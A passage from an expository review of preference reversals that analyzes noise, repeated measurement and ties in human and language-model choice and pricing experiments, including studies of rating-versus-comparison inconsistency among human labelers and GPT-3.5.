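| Whole group | 67.5% | 35% |

The group violates the same-side condition even though every member satisfies it. Members who prefer the safer option are noisy when they value the options, and members who prefer the riskier one are noisy when they choose, so both kinds of noise widen the gap in the same direction. If the noise is symmetric and nothing else is restricted, the group's two percentages can differ by up to 50 points. The gaps of about 40 points in Experiment I and in the study by Tversky and colleagues are within that limit.

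The same-side condition holds for groups if we also assume that how noisy people are is unrelated to what they prefer, and that their preferences are spread symmetrically around the average.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these conditions to 323 earlier experiments. Of these, 314 came from 42 studies of preference reversals, and the other nine compared single choices with the same choices inside a price list. In 72% of the experiments, people favored the safer option more when choosing than when valuing. The usual statistical test, which asks whether c and v are equal, rejects equality in 67%. But equality is the wrong thing to expect if one task is noisier. Under fairly standard assumptions, c and v would then be equal only if the average person happened to be indifferent between the options. The more appropriate tests give much lower figures:

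| Assumptions, besides stable preferences | Experiments that break the condition | Break it by more than sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences, and symmetric preferences | 45% | 20% |
| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences | 16% | 9% |
| Symmetric noise only | 11% | 3% |

The first row is the same-side condition. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that most of the earlier experiments are consistent with stable preferences. That is true, but the consistency is weak, because an experiment counts as a violation in the last column only if both percentages are clearly away from one half, on opposite sides. Experiment I would not qualify, because 51.0% is too close to 50%, even though its prices favored the $-bet almost nine times out of ten. And if the assumptions in the first row held everywhere, sampling error should produce violations in at most about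 5% of experiments, but the actual figure was four times that.

### Linking each person's answers

Group percentages omit who gave which answer. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore used data from two recent projects, conducted for purposes unrelated to preference reversals, in which the same people had made choices and stated valuations. The data contained 68,448 linked observations in 84 groupings. Within each grouping, everyone valued the same gamble and made a related choice in which the value of one option varied from person to person.

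This lets researchers estimate the value at which people would split evenly when choosing, and compare it with the average value people stated. If preferences are stable, the two should match. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and noise follow normal distributions (bell curves) and estimated the difference in two ways. They rejected stable preferences in 65 of the 84 groupings (77%) with one method and in 69 (82%) with the other.

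The differences had no consistent direction, however. Choices were more cautious than valuations in 54% of groupings by one method and 48% by the other. The direction seemed to depend on the problem. When people compared a sure sum with a gamble, they tended to be more cautious in choices if the gamble had two possible outcomes and in valuations if it had three. Comparisons between two gambles showed no clear tendency.

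This seems to conflict with the raw percentages from the same data, which show that in 80% of experiments people favored the safer option more when choosing than when valuing. The kind of asymmetry that the two-error model describes probably explains this. Choices were about twice as variable as valuations, and judging by the average valuation, the terms favored the riskier option in roughly 70% of observations. If most people prefer the riskier option but choose noisily, their choices will move toward an even split, and they'll appear to favor the safer option more in choices than in valuations. In the formula, p is below one half and r is greater than s, so the gap is positive.

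There are two reasons not to read too much into the missing direction. The groupings aren't pairs of P-bets and $-bets, and most explanations for the classic pattern rely on one option having a much larger prize. The stated values also weren't symmetric, with a median $2.77 above the mean, so some of the rejections may reflect a poor fit to the bell curve rather than unstable preferences. The linked data do show that the group percentages could detect very little. In the same experiments, the same-side test had found a clear violation only 12% of the time.

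### Repeating the questions

A more direct way to reduce noise is to ask the same person the same question several times. If errors are independent and less common than correct answers, the majority answer will be right more often than a single answer. In the earlier example, with error rates of 10% for choices and 30% for prices, taking the majority of seven answers reduces the rates to about 0.3% and 13%. The gap between the two kinds of reversal falls from 12 points to about 7 and would keep shrinking with more repetitions, whereas a gap caused by a real difference between the tasks would persist.

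*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) uses this approach. It first shows how easily noise can look like circular preferences. In its example, a person on average values a P-bet and a $-bet at the same sum of money, but is less certain about the $-bet. Offered a somewhat larger sum, the person still picks the $-bet over the money 27% of the time, but the P-bet only 7% of the time. In a direct choice between the bets, the person picks each half the time.

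The cycle that matches the standard reversal ($-bet over money, money over P-bet, P-bet over $-bet) then has a probability of .27 × .93 × .5, or about 12.6%. The opposite cycle has a probability of .5 × .07 × .73, or about 2.6%. Among 100 such people, a researcher might find 12 cycles in one direction and 3 in the other, and would take the difference as evidence of circular preferences if they used an ordinary significance test. Tversky and colleagues asked each question only once, so some of the circular choices they counted may have been noise of this kind.

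In their main experiment, Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 people choose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 (the P-bet) and a 25% chance of £50 (the $-bet). They also measured how much each bet was worth to each person in two ways. First, people chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, four times per sum, which let Loomes and Pogrebna estimate the sum at which a person would pick the bet half the time. Second, people stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider that always started at zero. The instructions avoided mentioning buying, selling or prices.

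| How the values were obtained | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from repeated choices | 12 people | 1 person |
| Median of four stated values | 117 people | 1 person |

Only 7% of people reversed when their values came from choices, but nearly two-thirds did when they stated values directly. Of those 117 people, 102 had chosen the P-bet all eight times. Random slips can't plausibly explain why 85 people chose the P-bet every time but gave the $-bet a median value above £12, which is more than the P-bet could ever pay.

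The stated values were also fairly reliable. People who put a high value on this $-bet tended to put a high value on a second, similar one, with a rank correlation of .92. But the rank correlation between the stated value of the $-bet and the value inferred from choices was only .17, so the valuation task seems to have measured something stable about each person that had little to do with their choices. The stated value of the $-bet averaged £18.32, compared with £6.55 inferred from choices. For the P-bet, the two averages were close, at £8.87 and £8.18.

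Some researchers give noise a larger part. *Are Preference Reversals Errors?* (Schmidt and Hey, 2004) attributed a considerable fraction of reversals to pricing errors and few to errors in choice. The study asked people to choose on three occasions but to state each kind of price less often, which makes it hard to separate a random slip from a habit of overpricing. *Preference Reversals: The Impact of Truth-Revealing Monetary Incentives* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2010) reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that when honest answers paid best, a model of stable preferences with errors fit the data as well as any model could. Loomes and Pogrebna also used such incentives and still found 117 standard reversals to one opposite reversal. Their study had only one main pair of bets, but it followed each person through many repetitions, which helps separate errors from stable habits, so I expect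 it to be the better guide to pairs with such different prizes.

### Measuring inconsistency in a language model

Researchers can ask a language model the same question repeatedly, and it won't remember its earlier answers if each question goes into a fresh session. But then no choice corresponds to a particular pair of prices. The 2026 experiment on four language models therefore used two measures based on the overall shares, c and v.

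Inconsistency is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn price comparison favor different bets:

inconsistency = c(1−v) + (1−c)v

The first term covers standard reversals and the second covers opposite ones. Suppose a model chooses the P-bet in 8 of 10 samples, so c is 0.8. It prices the P-bet higher in 30% of comparisons, the $-bet higher in 60%, and both equally in 10%. Splitting the ties evenly gives v = 0.35. Inconsistency is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

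This number mixes real disagreement with randomness. A model that answers both questions by tossing a coin has an inconsistency of 0.5, although the two tasks favor the same bet equally often. The second measure is the smallest amount of disagreement that the two shares allow:

lower bound = |c−v|

In the example, if choices and prices agreed as often as possible, 35% of the pairs would favor the P-bet in both tasks and 20% would favor the $-bet in both. The remaining 45% must be reversals, so the lower bound on the reversal rate is 0.45. This bound also equals the difference between the rates of the two kinds of reversal, 0.52 − 0.07, which connects it to the two-error model. For the coin-tossing model, the lower bound is 0.

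A positive lower bound shows that the two tasks gave different distributions of answers, but not that the underlying preference changed. If c is 0.95 and v is 0.6, the lower bound is 0.35, and noisier prices could account for all of it. The example with 0.8 and 0.35 is stronger evidence because the shares are on opposite sides of one half. One model answering one fixed question many times is closer to O'Donoghue and colleagues' single person than to a mixed group, so it is reasonable to apply the stricter condition to each pair separately. Averaging over many pairs or several models first would bring back the problem with pooling.

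But ten samples are not many. A fair coin lands heads in at least 8 of 10 flips about 5% of the time. The lower bound is also biased upward in small samples because it ignores the sign of c−v. If c and v are both truly 0.5 and each estimate comes from ten independent yes-or-no answers, the lower bound will average about 0.18 when it should be 0. Researchers can correct for this by simulating what noise alone would produce, or by averaging c−v with its sign.

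### Designing a test

Any test for reversals, in people or models, should repeat each format as well as compare the formats. How often a person or model contradicts an earlier answer in the same format shows how much disagreement to expect from noise. In *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, Birnbaum and Schmidt estimated error rates from repeated presentations of the same choice and found that very few people repeated an intransitive pattern. Repetition only works if the answers are reasonably independent, so it helps to separate the repeats with other questions. It also can't remove a bias that recurs every time, such as a model's tendency to favor the first option, unless the researcher varies the order.

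Each answer should also stay linked to the judge who gave it. If one group of labelers gives ratings and another makes comparisons, a contradiction between the formats may only mean the groups have different tastes. Even if the same labelers do both, pooling their answers can hide who is noisy and where. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting choices and valuations from the same people for this reason.

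Ties should be counted separately, because the way a researcher handles them can create or hide a reversal. Suppose 50 people choose between two options: 30 pick the safer one, 10 pick the riskier one, and 10 are indifferent. The share favoring the safer option is 60% if the researcher keeps the indifferent people in the total, 70% if they are split evenly between the options, and 75% if they are dropped. The problem is worse with a five-point rating scale, because many pairs of answers will get the same score. A labeler who gives two answers a 4 each and then picks one of them has not contradicted the ratings. Two formats strictly contradict each other only when each produces a winner and the winners differ.

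Finally, researchers should say in advance which option each format will favor, and on which pairs. With enough pairs and enough ways to sort them, some lopsided pattern will turn up by chance. Even a result in the predicted direction is not conclusive, because unequal noise can produce it too, so the best predictions describe patterns that noise would not produce. A good example is Shubatt and Yang's prediction that a change of unit would remove the contradiction.

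## Testing language models with choices and prices

In 2026 an experimenter asked four language models Lichtenstein and Slovic's two questions: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. On average the models showed the classic reversal, but it is harder to tell how often any one model's answers really contradicted each other.

### The choice-and-price experiment

For each pair of bets, the experimenter asked the model three questions in separate calls: which bet it preferred, what selling price it would set on the P-bet, and what price it would set on the $-bet. Twenty-eight pairs matched a P-bet with a $-bet. In some of these pairs the two bets had nearly equal average values, while in others one bet was worth modestly more. Eight more pairs, in which one bet was plainly better than the other, served as checks.

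Each question came in three formats. The primary format gave the chances as decimals, another gave them as fractions, and a third framed the choice in terms of ownership, which brings it closer to the selling-price question. Each model answered at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, which affect how much it reasons before answering. The total was 36 pairs × 3 questions × 3 formats × 2 settings × 4 models × 10 answers, or 25,920 calls. The experimenter preregistered the study and balanced the order of the bets. No model refused outright, and only nine answers were unreadable.

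These are the averages for the 28 main pairs in the primary format:

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Inconsistency was low on the eight checks, so the models could compare bets when there was no tradeoff. All four became more consistent at the highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 the most and GPT-5.5 the least. But the reasoning setting can change several things at once. For example, visible answers were almost ten times as long at the highest setting, which may have helped. Longer answers can't be the only cause, because Gemini also became more consistent while its visible answers got slightly shorter.

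### Randomness and real disagreement

The total inconsistency includes randomness, so it overstates how much the results of the two tasks differed. A model whose choices and prices always agreed within a session, but which favored the P-bet in 60% of sessions and the $-bet in 40%, would still have an inconsistency of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, almost exactly the figure at the lowest setting.

The lower bound for this imaginary model would be zero, though, and the real models had a lower bound of 34.2%. Subtracting the lower bound from the total gives the part of the inconsistency that could be due to random pairing. That part fell from 14.2 points at the lowest setting to 3.6 at the highest, while the lower bound fell by only 7.1 points. So about 60% of the improvement came from the models answering more predictably, and the rest from their choices and prices moving closer together. Most of the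 disagreement between the tasks is still there, but a developer who sees a model give the same answer every time could easily conclude that reasoning has fixed the problem.

The disagreement also had a consistent direction. Classic reversals exceeded opposite ones by an average of 29.4 points at the lowest setting and 20.1 at the highest. Comparing these gaps with the lower bounds, which ignore direction, implies that at both settings roughly 90% of the disagreement that pairing couldn't remove went in the classic direction. Sampling error alone would not favor one direction like this, but noise larger in one task than in the other could.

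### What the averages hide

Symmetric noise can't explain a model's answers to a given pair if its choices mostly favor one bet and its prices mostly favor the other. In terms of the earlier measures, the shares c and v are then on opposite sides of one half. Rearranging the inconsistency formula gives a simple way to check for this:

inconsistency = ½ − 2(c−½)(v−½)

Inconsistency is below 50% when both shares are on the same side of one half, because the product is then positive, and above 50% when they are on opposite sides. So, apart from sampling error, the condition fails for a particular model and pair exactly when inconsistency is above 50%.

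The overall averages are below 50%, but they can't show how many individual results are above it. At the lowest setting, the condition could hold everywhere only if almost every model–pair combination had choices or prices that split about evenly. That seems unlikely unless many prices were tied. At the highest setting, two very different sets of results would both roughly match the averages:

- The models reverse completely on 27% of pairs, always choosing the P-bet and always pricing the $-bet higher, and are consistent on the rest.
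- The models always choose the P-bet but price both bets the same on 54% of pairs, and are consistent on the rest.

The second set contains no strict contradictions. It produces similar figures because the experimenter split ties evenly, so a pair with tied prices counts as half a reversal. Prices within 25 cents of each other also counted as tied. Some of the pairs were designed to have nearly equal values, so a model that prices each bet at its average value would produce many ties.

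Such a model would still have to choose the P-bet, and there is evidence that models are cautious in this way. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They then estimated how strongly each model avoided risk, using this formula for a portfolio's value:

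V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A positive β means the model is risk averse. All 12 models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 35%. The safer portfolio has the higher value whenever β is above 0.0045, so the most risk-averse model would choose it and the least risk-averse would not.

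Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found that even models that otherwise chose the option worth more on average tended to avoid risk when the options were about equal in value. They offered nine models a choice between a sure sum and a 50:50 gamble. Five took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average. But when the two options were worth the same on average, most models took the gamble in 11 to 38% of trials.

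A model that prices by average value and chooses cautiously would also produce some genuine reversals. If the $-bet has a slightly higher average value, the model will price it higher but may still choose the P-bet. If the P-bet has the higher average value, the model's choice and prices will agree. People, by contrast, usually price the $-bet well above its average value. Comparing the models' prices with the average values would show whether the models overprice the $-bet too. Counting strict contradictions separately for each kind of pair would show how much of the effect comes from ties.

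### Why the models might reverse

One explanation is that models, like people, give the prize more weight when pricing a bet than when choosing between two. The results are consistent with this but don't isolate it as the cause, because the models also saw both bets when choosing and only one when pricing.

Marks and Vollberg's study suggests that seeing options together can by itself change a model's ratings a great deal. The researchers asked models how happy or unhappy they would feel about winning or losing various sums, on a scale from −50 to 50. The models rated each sum in a separate prompt in one condition and all the sums in a single prompt in another. The researchers then fitted curves in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the amount raised to some power. For the two models they tested most thoroughly, the power was about 0.16 to 0.20 in separate prompts and 0.87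 to 0.98 in a single prompt. Winning £10 gets a rating 1.6 times as high as winning £1 if the power is 0.2, and 9.5 times as high if it is 0.98.

The same model, using the same scale, nearly ignored the size of a prize when it rated prizes separately but treated it almost proportionally when it rated them together. When the models could see their earlier ratings, the results fell in between. This doesn't explain why a model would overvalue the $-bet, since separate ratings made large prizes count for less. But it does mean that rating an answer alone may not be interchangeable with rating it beside others, even when the instructions and scale are identical. Marks and Vollberg also found that a model's own ratings generally didn't explain its choices any better than the sums of money did.

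A model might also have several ways of responding, each consistent, and switch between them. This can explain random inconsistency, as in the 60% example, but if the mixture is the same in both tasks, the model would favor the P-bet equally often in its choices and its prices. To produce a gap, the question would have to influence which way the model responds. For example, the model might calculate when asked for a price and give a quick, cautious answer when asked to choose. For someone collecting training data, this has much the same consequences as weights that depend on the task.

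Asking for the choice and both prices in one session would show whether a model contradicts answers it can still see. It would probably contradict itself less than it would across separate sessions. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked its questions in separate sessions because models tend to give answers consistent with their earlier ones. But agreement within a session wouldn't show that separately collected choices and prices agree, and the later answers could just repeat whatever the first question prompted. Varying the order of the questions would help detect this.

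### Imitation

Models may also have learned the reversal from people, either from ordinary human decisions or from research on the effect. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 copy human behavior described in a prompt. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that could be exchanged one for one. In some sessions, they told the models that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, which shows only that people prefer more money. The models still favored Tenits in their own choices.

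In another study, Yechiam and Tarabeih described to two models an experiment in which people either gave losses more weight than gains or were eager to gamble. Both models moved toward the behavior described, and it made no clear difference whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also showed the models research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. After reading the abstract of a paper that put the weight on losses at 1.96 times that on gains, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily. After reading an abstract that put it at 1.07 times, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.04 times as heavily. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling, since the models copied behavior that the papers described as a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided,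 so they may just have been following instructions. The currency experiment is better evidence of copying because it had no such instruction.

All of these results depend on text in the prompt, but the choice-and-price experiment didn't show the models any human results. Imitation could therefore explain its reversals only if the models had picked up the pattern in training. Some indirect evidence suggests that training makes models more like people in this respect. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, all from experiments that had revealed human biases. Newer and larger models generally gave more human-like answers about preferences but more rational ones about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and the newer Claude 3 Opus to four.

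Bini and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible, because it rewards models for matching human preferences. If so, reward models could pass a human reversal on to the language models that later produce their training data. But this is a conjecture, and the newer models in the study also differed from the older ones in size and training data. The study's models were also much older than those in the choice-and-price experiment.

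Other evidence suggests that models don't simply reproduce well-known biases. Loss aversion is among the most famous findings in the field, and published estimates suggest that people weight losses around twice as heavily as gains. In Marks and Vollberg's choice experiments, the models weighted losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily as gains. When rating single outcomes, most of the models even gave gains more weight than losses, the opposite of what the literature reports for people.

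A better test would disguise the task by using unfamiliar bets or a different setting, such as choosing which sales lead to pursue and estimating how much each is worth. If the models reverse because they recognize the standard gambles, the effect should weaken in these versions. If the effect comes from the units of the response, it should persist in the disguised task but change when the models give values as probabilities instead of money. Shubatt and Yang's experiment with people already provides the design.

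### Other ways of asking the same model

Comparisons of other methods have also found large disagreements, and some are easier to interpret than the gambles. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrowed a method economists use to study goods that nobody buys or sells, such as cleaner rivers. They gave six models a published survey about water quality and asked each to advise a family on how to vote on a policy that would improve the water at the cost of a yearly tax for five years.

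In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended that a family with an income of $75,000 vote yes in all 600 of its answers, including those at the highest tax of $3,000 a year. But when Alexander and Kling asked for the most a family should pay, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650, depending on the policy. GPT-4o mini recommended a yes vote 87% of the time at $3,000, but its median maximums were between $400 and $1,200. The question about the maximum described a richer family, with an income of $100,000, which should have raised the answers if it had any effect.

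This is a contradiction, since nobody should pay $3,000 for something worth at most $1,650 to them. The models may have a habit of saying yes rather than a different value for clean water in each format, and Alexander and Kling didn't test whether reversing the two voting options changed the votes. Whatever the cause, a developer who used only the votes would conclude that cost hardly affects these models' choices, while one who used only the stated maximums would get a usable but unreliable number. Haiku and GPT-4o more than doubled their maximums when they were allowed to reason first.

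The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved much more sensibly in the votes. They recommended a yes vote less often as the tax rose, and gave higher values for larger improvements and for richer families. Alexander and Kling didn't ask these two for a maximum, so we don't know whether the models' answers would agree across the two formats.

A developer can also infer a model's prices from its choices instead of asking for them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used this method to estimate how much money each feature was worth to a model. The larger models' values were mostly economically sensible, but the estimates varied widely when the prompt was reworded. To study reversals, a developer could compare the inferred prices with prices that the model states directly. This would repeat Loomes and Pogrebna's test, which separated circular choices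 from mispricing in people.

Some studies compare what a model says it values with what it does in a particular situation. Gu, Wang and Han asked models about general principles and then gave them specific choices. On average, the share of answers that followed a principle differed by 37 percentage points between the general questions and the specific choices for GPT-4.1, and by 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the two weren't always equivalent. One general question asks whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when choosing a partner. The specific version tells the model that it is a man named Peter and asks which of two women he likes. A model can believe that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the woman with the higher income. Part of the 37-point difference may therefore come from asking a different question, which doesn't violate procedure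 invariance.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show that how well a model's stated values match its decisions can depend heavily on which answers it is allowed to give. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, twice for each of 24 models, once by asking in the abstract which of two values was more important and once from the model's decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models always had to pick a side, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could give neutral answers to the dilemmas as well, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below.

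The same models were being scored on a different set of comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and every model gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the abstract questions. The 0.7 therefore describes agreement only on comparisons where the model chose a side. In the last condition, some models gave so many neutral answers that few choices remained for ranking the values, so a correlation near zero is weak evidence of contradiction. Forced answers have the opposite problem, because they make indifference look like a preference.

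### Coherent choices

There is also good evidence that models have orderly preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and used the answers to estimate a utility for every outcome, meaning a number for how much the model values it. Their formula for the chance of choosing x over y is:

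P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the bell curve. The model works much like the Bradley–Terry model, except that some outcomes can have noisier utilities than others.

These utilities were better at predicting larger models' choices, including only choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, which made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. The value they gave a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Buchanan and Foster also found mostly consistent choices. All 12 of their models favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their choices were transitive at least 86% of the time, usually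 much more often.

These findings are evidence against models answering at random, but they only concern choices. A model's choices and prices can each be perfectly coherent and still contradict each other. Consider three bets: an 80% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of $40. Each is worth $8 on average. Suppose a model always chooses the bet with the better chance of winning, but always sets a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Neither its choices nor its prices contain cycles, so a utility function would fit either set perfectly on its own, but all three pairs of bets are reversals. Loomes and Pogrebna found a similar pattern in people, whose answers were highly regular within each task but differed between tasks.

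The same problem applies to a reward model. If it predicts held-out comparisons accurately, one score can summarize those comparisons, but that score may not match ratings of the same answers.

Mazeika and colleagues tested their utilities against answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is substantial agreement when there are many possible answers, but the method could still matter a good deal, and both tasks involve choosing. Another of their results suggests a sharper disagreement between methods. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

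In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) question whether even the choices are as coherent as they seem. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One set runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair.

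If a model picks mild happiness over some other outcome, it should pick great happiness over that outcome at least as often. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two levels of the same outcome, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But when the models compared each level with an unrelated outcome, their chance of picking the level rose or stayed the same with every improvement in only 59.5% of cases. In an example from *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared levels of happiness with saving an alligator's life. It became less likely to choose happiness after two of the increases in happiness, including the last.

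The scores are a rough guide to how coherent each model is. The measure is strict, because a drop of one answer in 20 at any of the six steps counts as a failure. Most of the curves still rose overall, and a curve that never falls fit the average curve closely. The measure is also lenient in one way, because a model that always picks the unrelated outcome passes automatically. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its choices barely changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top.

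The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Randomly chosen outcomes are usually far apart in value, so a model can rank them without cycles even if it's unreliable about small differences. Ajayi and colleagues deliberately tested small differences. The classic reversal also appears when two options are close in value. Many of the comparisons a labeler or model judge must make between good answers to the same prompt are similarly close.

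The studies disagree more directly about whether larger models are more coherent. Within the GPT-5.4 family, Ajayi and colleagues found that the mid-sized model did better than the largest one. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes, from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the largest. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites similar findings by Tak and colleagues, who found that models often violated the axioms of expected utility theory, but less so when they reasoned for longer. Together with the choice-and-price experiment, these results make reasoning the most promising of these remedies, although it didn't help every model. Of the three other models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3-Super improved slightly with it, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse.

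## Testing human labelers with ratings and comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested procedure invariance directly on chatbot answers three years before the choice-and-price experiment with gambles. In *Peering Through Preferences*, they collected ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same answers and found that the two were inconsistent about 60% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence for preference reversals, because most of the inconsistencies involve ties and different people supplied the ratings and the comparisons.

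### How the study worked

Bansal and colleagues took about 5,200 instructions and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, write five answers to each. For ratings, GPT-3.5 saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 7. For comparisons, it saw two answers to the same instruction and picked the better one. (The researchers call these "rankings," but each involved only two answers.) A pair's ratings also imply a winner, the answer with the higher score, so the researchers checked whether the two formats agreed on 42,000 pairs.

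Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 500 of the pairs that GPT-3.5 had compared. Four workers rated each answer and four compared each pair, with the option of calling the two answers equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgments into one verdict per format. They apparently averaged the ratings and rounded to a whole number, and took a majority vote on the comparisons.

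### What the 60% contains

The study counts any difference between the two verdicts as a disagreement. Two answers that both get a 5 count as inconsistent if a worker then prefers one of them, just as they would if the formats had picked opposite winners. The published results allow these cases to be separated:

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
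| Tie in the comparisons only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Different winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties account for about three-quarters of the human disagreement and 85% of GPT-3.5's. Only the last row contains strict contradictions.

The headline exaggerates how often the formats contradict each other, but those low percentages are partly due to the many ties, since a strict contradiction requires a winner in both formats. Among pairs that had one in both, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 50%.

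GPT-3.5 had no option to call a pair equal. The researchers asked it about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed, which happened for 47% of pairs. The order of the answers decided the result in those cases, so the ties don't necessarily mean that the judges were indifferent.

Rounding could distort the human ratings too. Suppose three workers' scores add up to 14 for one answer and 16 for the other. The averages, 4.67 and 5.33, both round to 5, so the answers tie. If the totals are 13 and 14, the averages round to 4 and 5, and the second answer wins by a full point, although the real gap is only 0.33, half the gap in the first example.

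Many of the strict contradictions may depend on small rating gaps. The average difference in human ratings was 1.28 points when the two formats produced different winners and 1.58 when they produced the same one. If every score is a whole number, the smallest possible gap is one point, so at least 72% of the contradicted pairs were only a point apart, making them close calls like the gambles on which people reverse their preferences.

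### Disagreement between people

In this study, 13 workers gave the ratings and a different 13 made the comparisons, so the human data can't show that any one person reversed a preference. Later work has sometimes missed this; for example, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two sets of judgments as coming from the same annotators.

The two ratings in a pair may have come from different workers, as they seem to have in the paper's examples. If a lenient worker rates the worse answer and a strict one rates the better answer, the worse answer can get the higher score. Differences in strictness can be large. In Zhao and colleagues' own study, art experts rated paintings from 1 to 5, and one expert's average score was 2.30 while another's was 3.65, though they didn't all rate the same paintings.

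To see whether the format adds anything, we need to know how much people disagree when they use the same one. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of the other three and found 62.7% agreement. That seems much better than the 40.6% agreement between formats, but the researchers scored the two figures differently. In the 62.7% figure, a tie on one side and a winner on the other earns half credit. Scoring the formats the same way gives:

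40.6% + ½ × (27.5% + 17.5%) = 63.1%

By this measure, the ratings and comparisons agreed with each other about as well as one worker agreed with three others doing the same task.

The format may still have had an effect. Each format's verdict combined three people's judgments, so it should be more reliable than a single worker's. If the formats measured the same thing, they should probably have agreed more often than one worker did with a group. But the judgments were so noisy that the study had little chance of isolating a format effect. With this many ties, two unrelated sets of verdicts would score about 56%.

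Other comparison data are noisy as well. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), two screened experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons. People are also inconsistent with their own earlier choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing what they had chosen before. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better." The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Still, about a third of a person's comparisons can change even when the format stays the same.

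GPT-3.5 made both the ratings and the comparisons, so differences between labelers can't explain its inconsistency. However, the rating prompt included an instruction to think step by step before giving a score, while the comparison prompt included an instruction to print only the choice. Some of the inconsistency may come from reasoning in one task and not the other.

### Looking for a direction

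With gambles, most reversals go in the same direction. Bansal and colleagues labeled the answers in each pair "response 1" and "response 2," which doesn't indicate what kind of answer each one was. In the human data, response 1 was rated higher but lost the comparison in 7.8% of pairs, and response 2 was rated higher but lost in 6.4%.

That near-even split would appear even if the formats had strong and opposite biases. Suppose ratings always favored the longer answer and comparisons always favored the shorter one. If the longer answer were response 1 half the time, the two kinds of contradiction would be equally common. Finding the direction of any bias requires sorting the answers by a meaningful property, such as length or accuracy.

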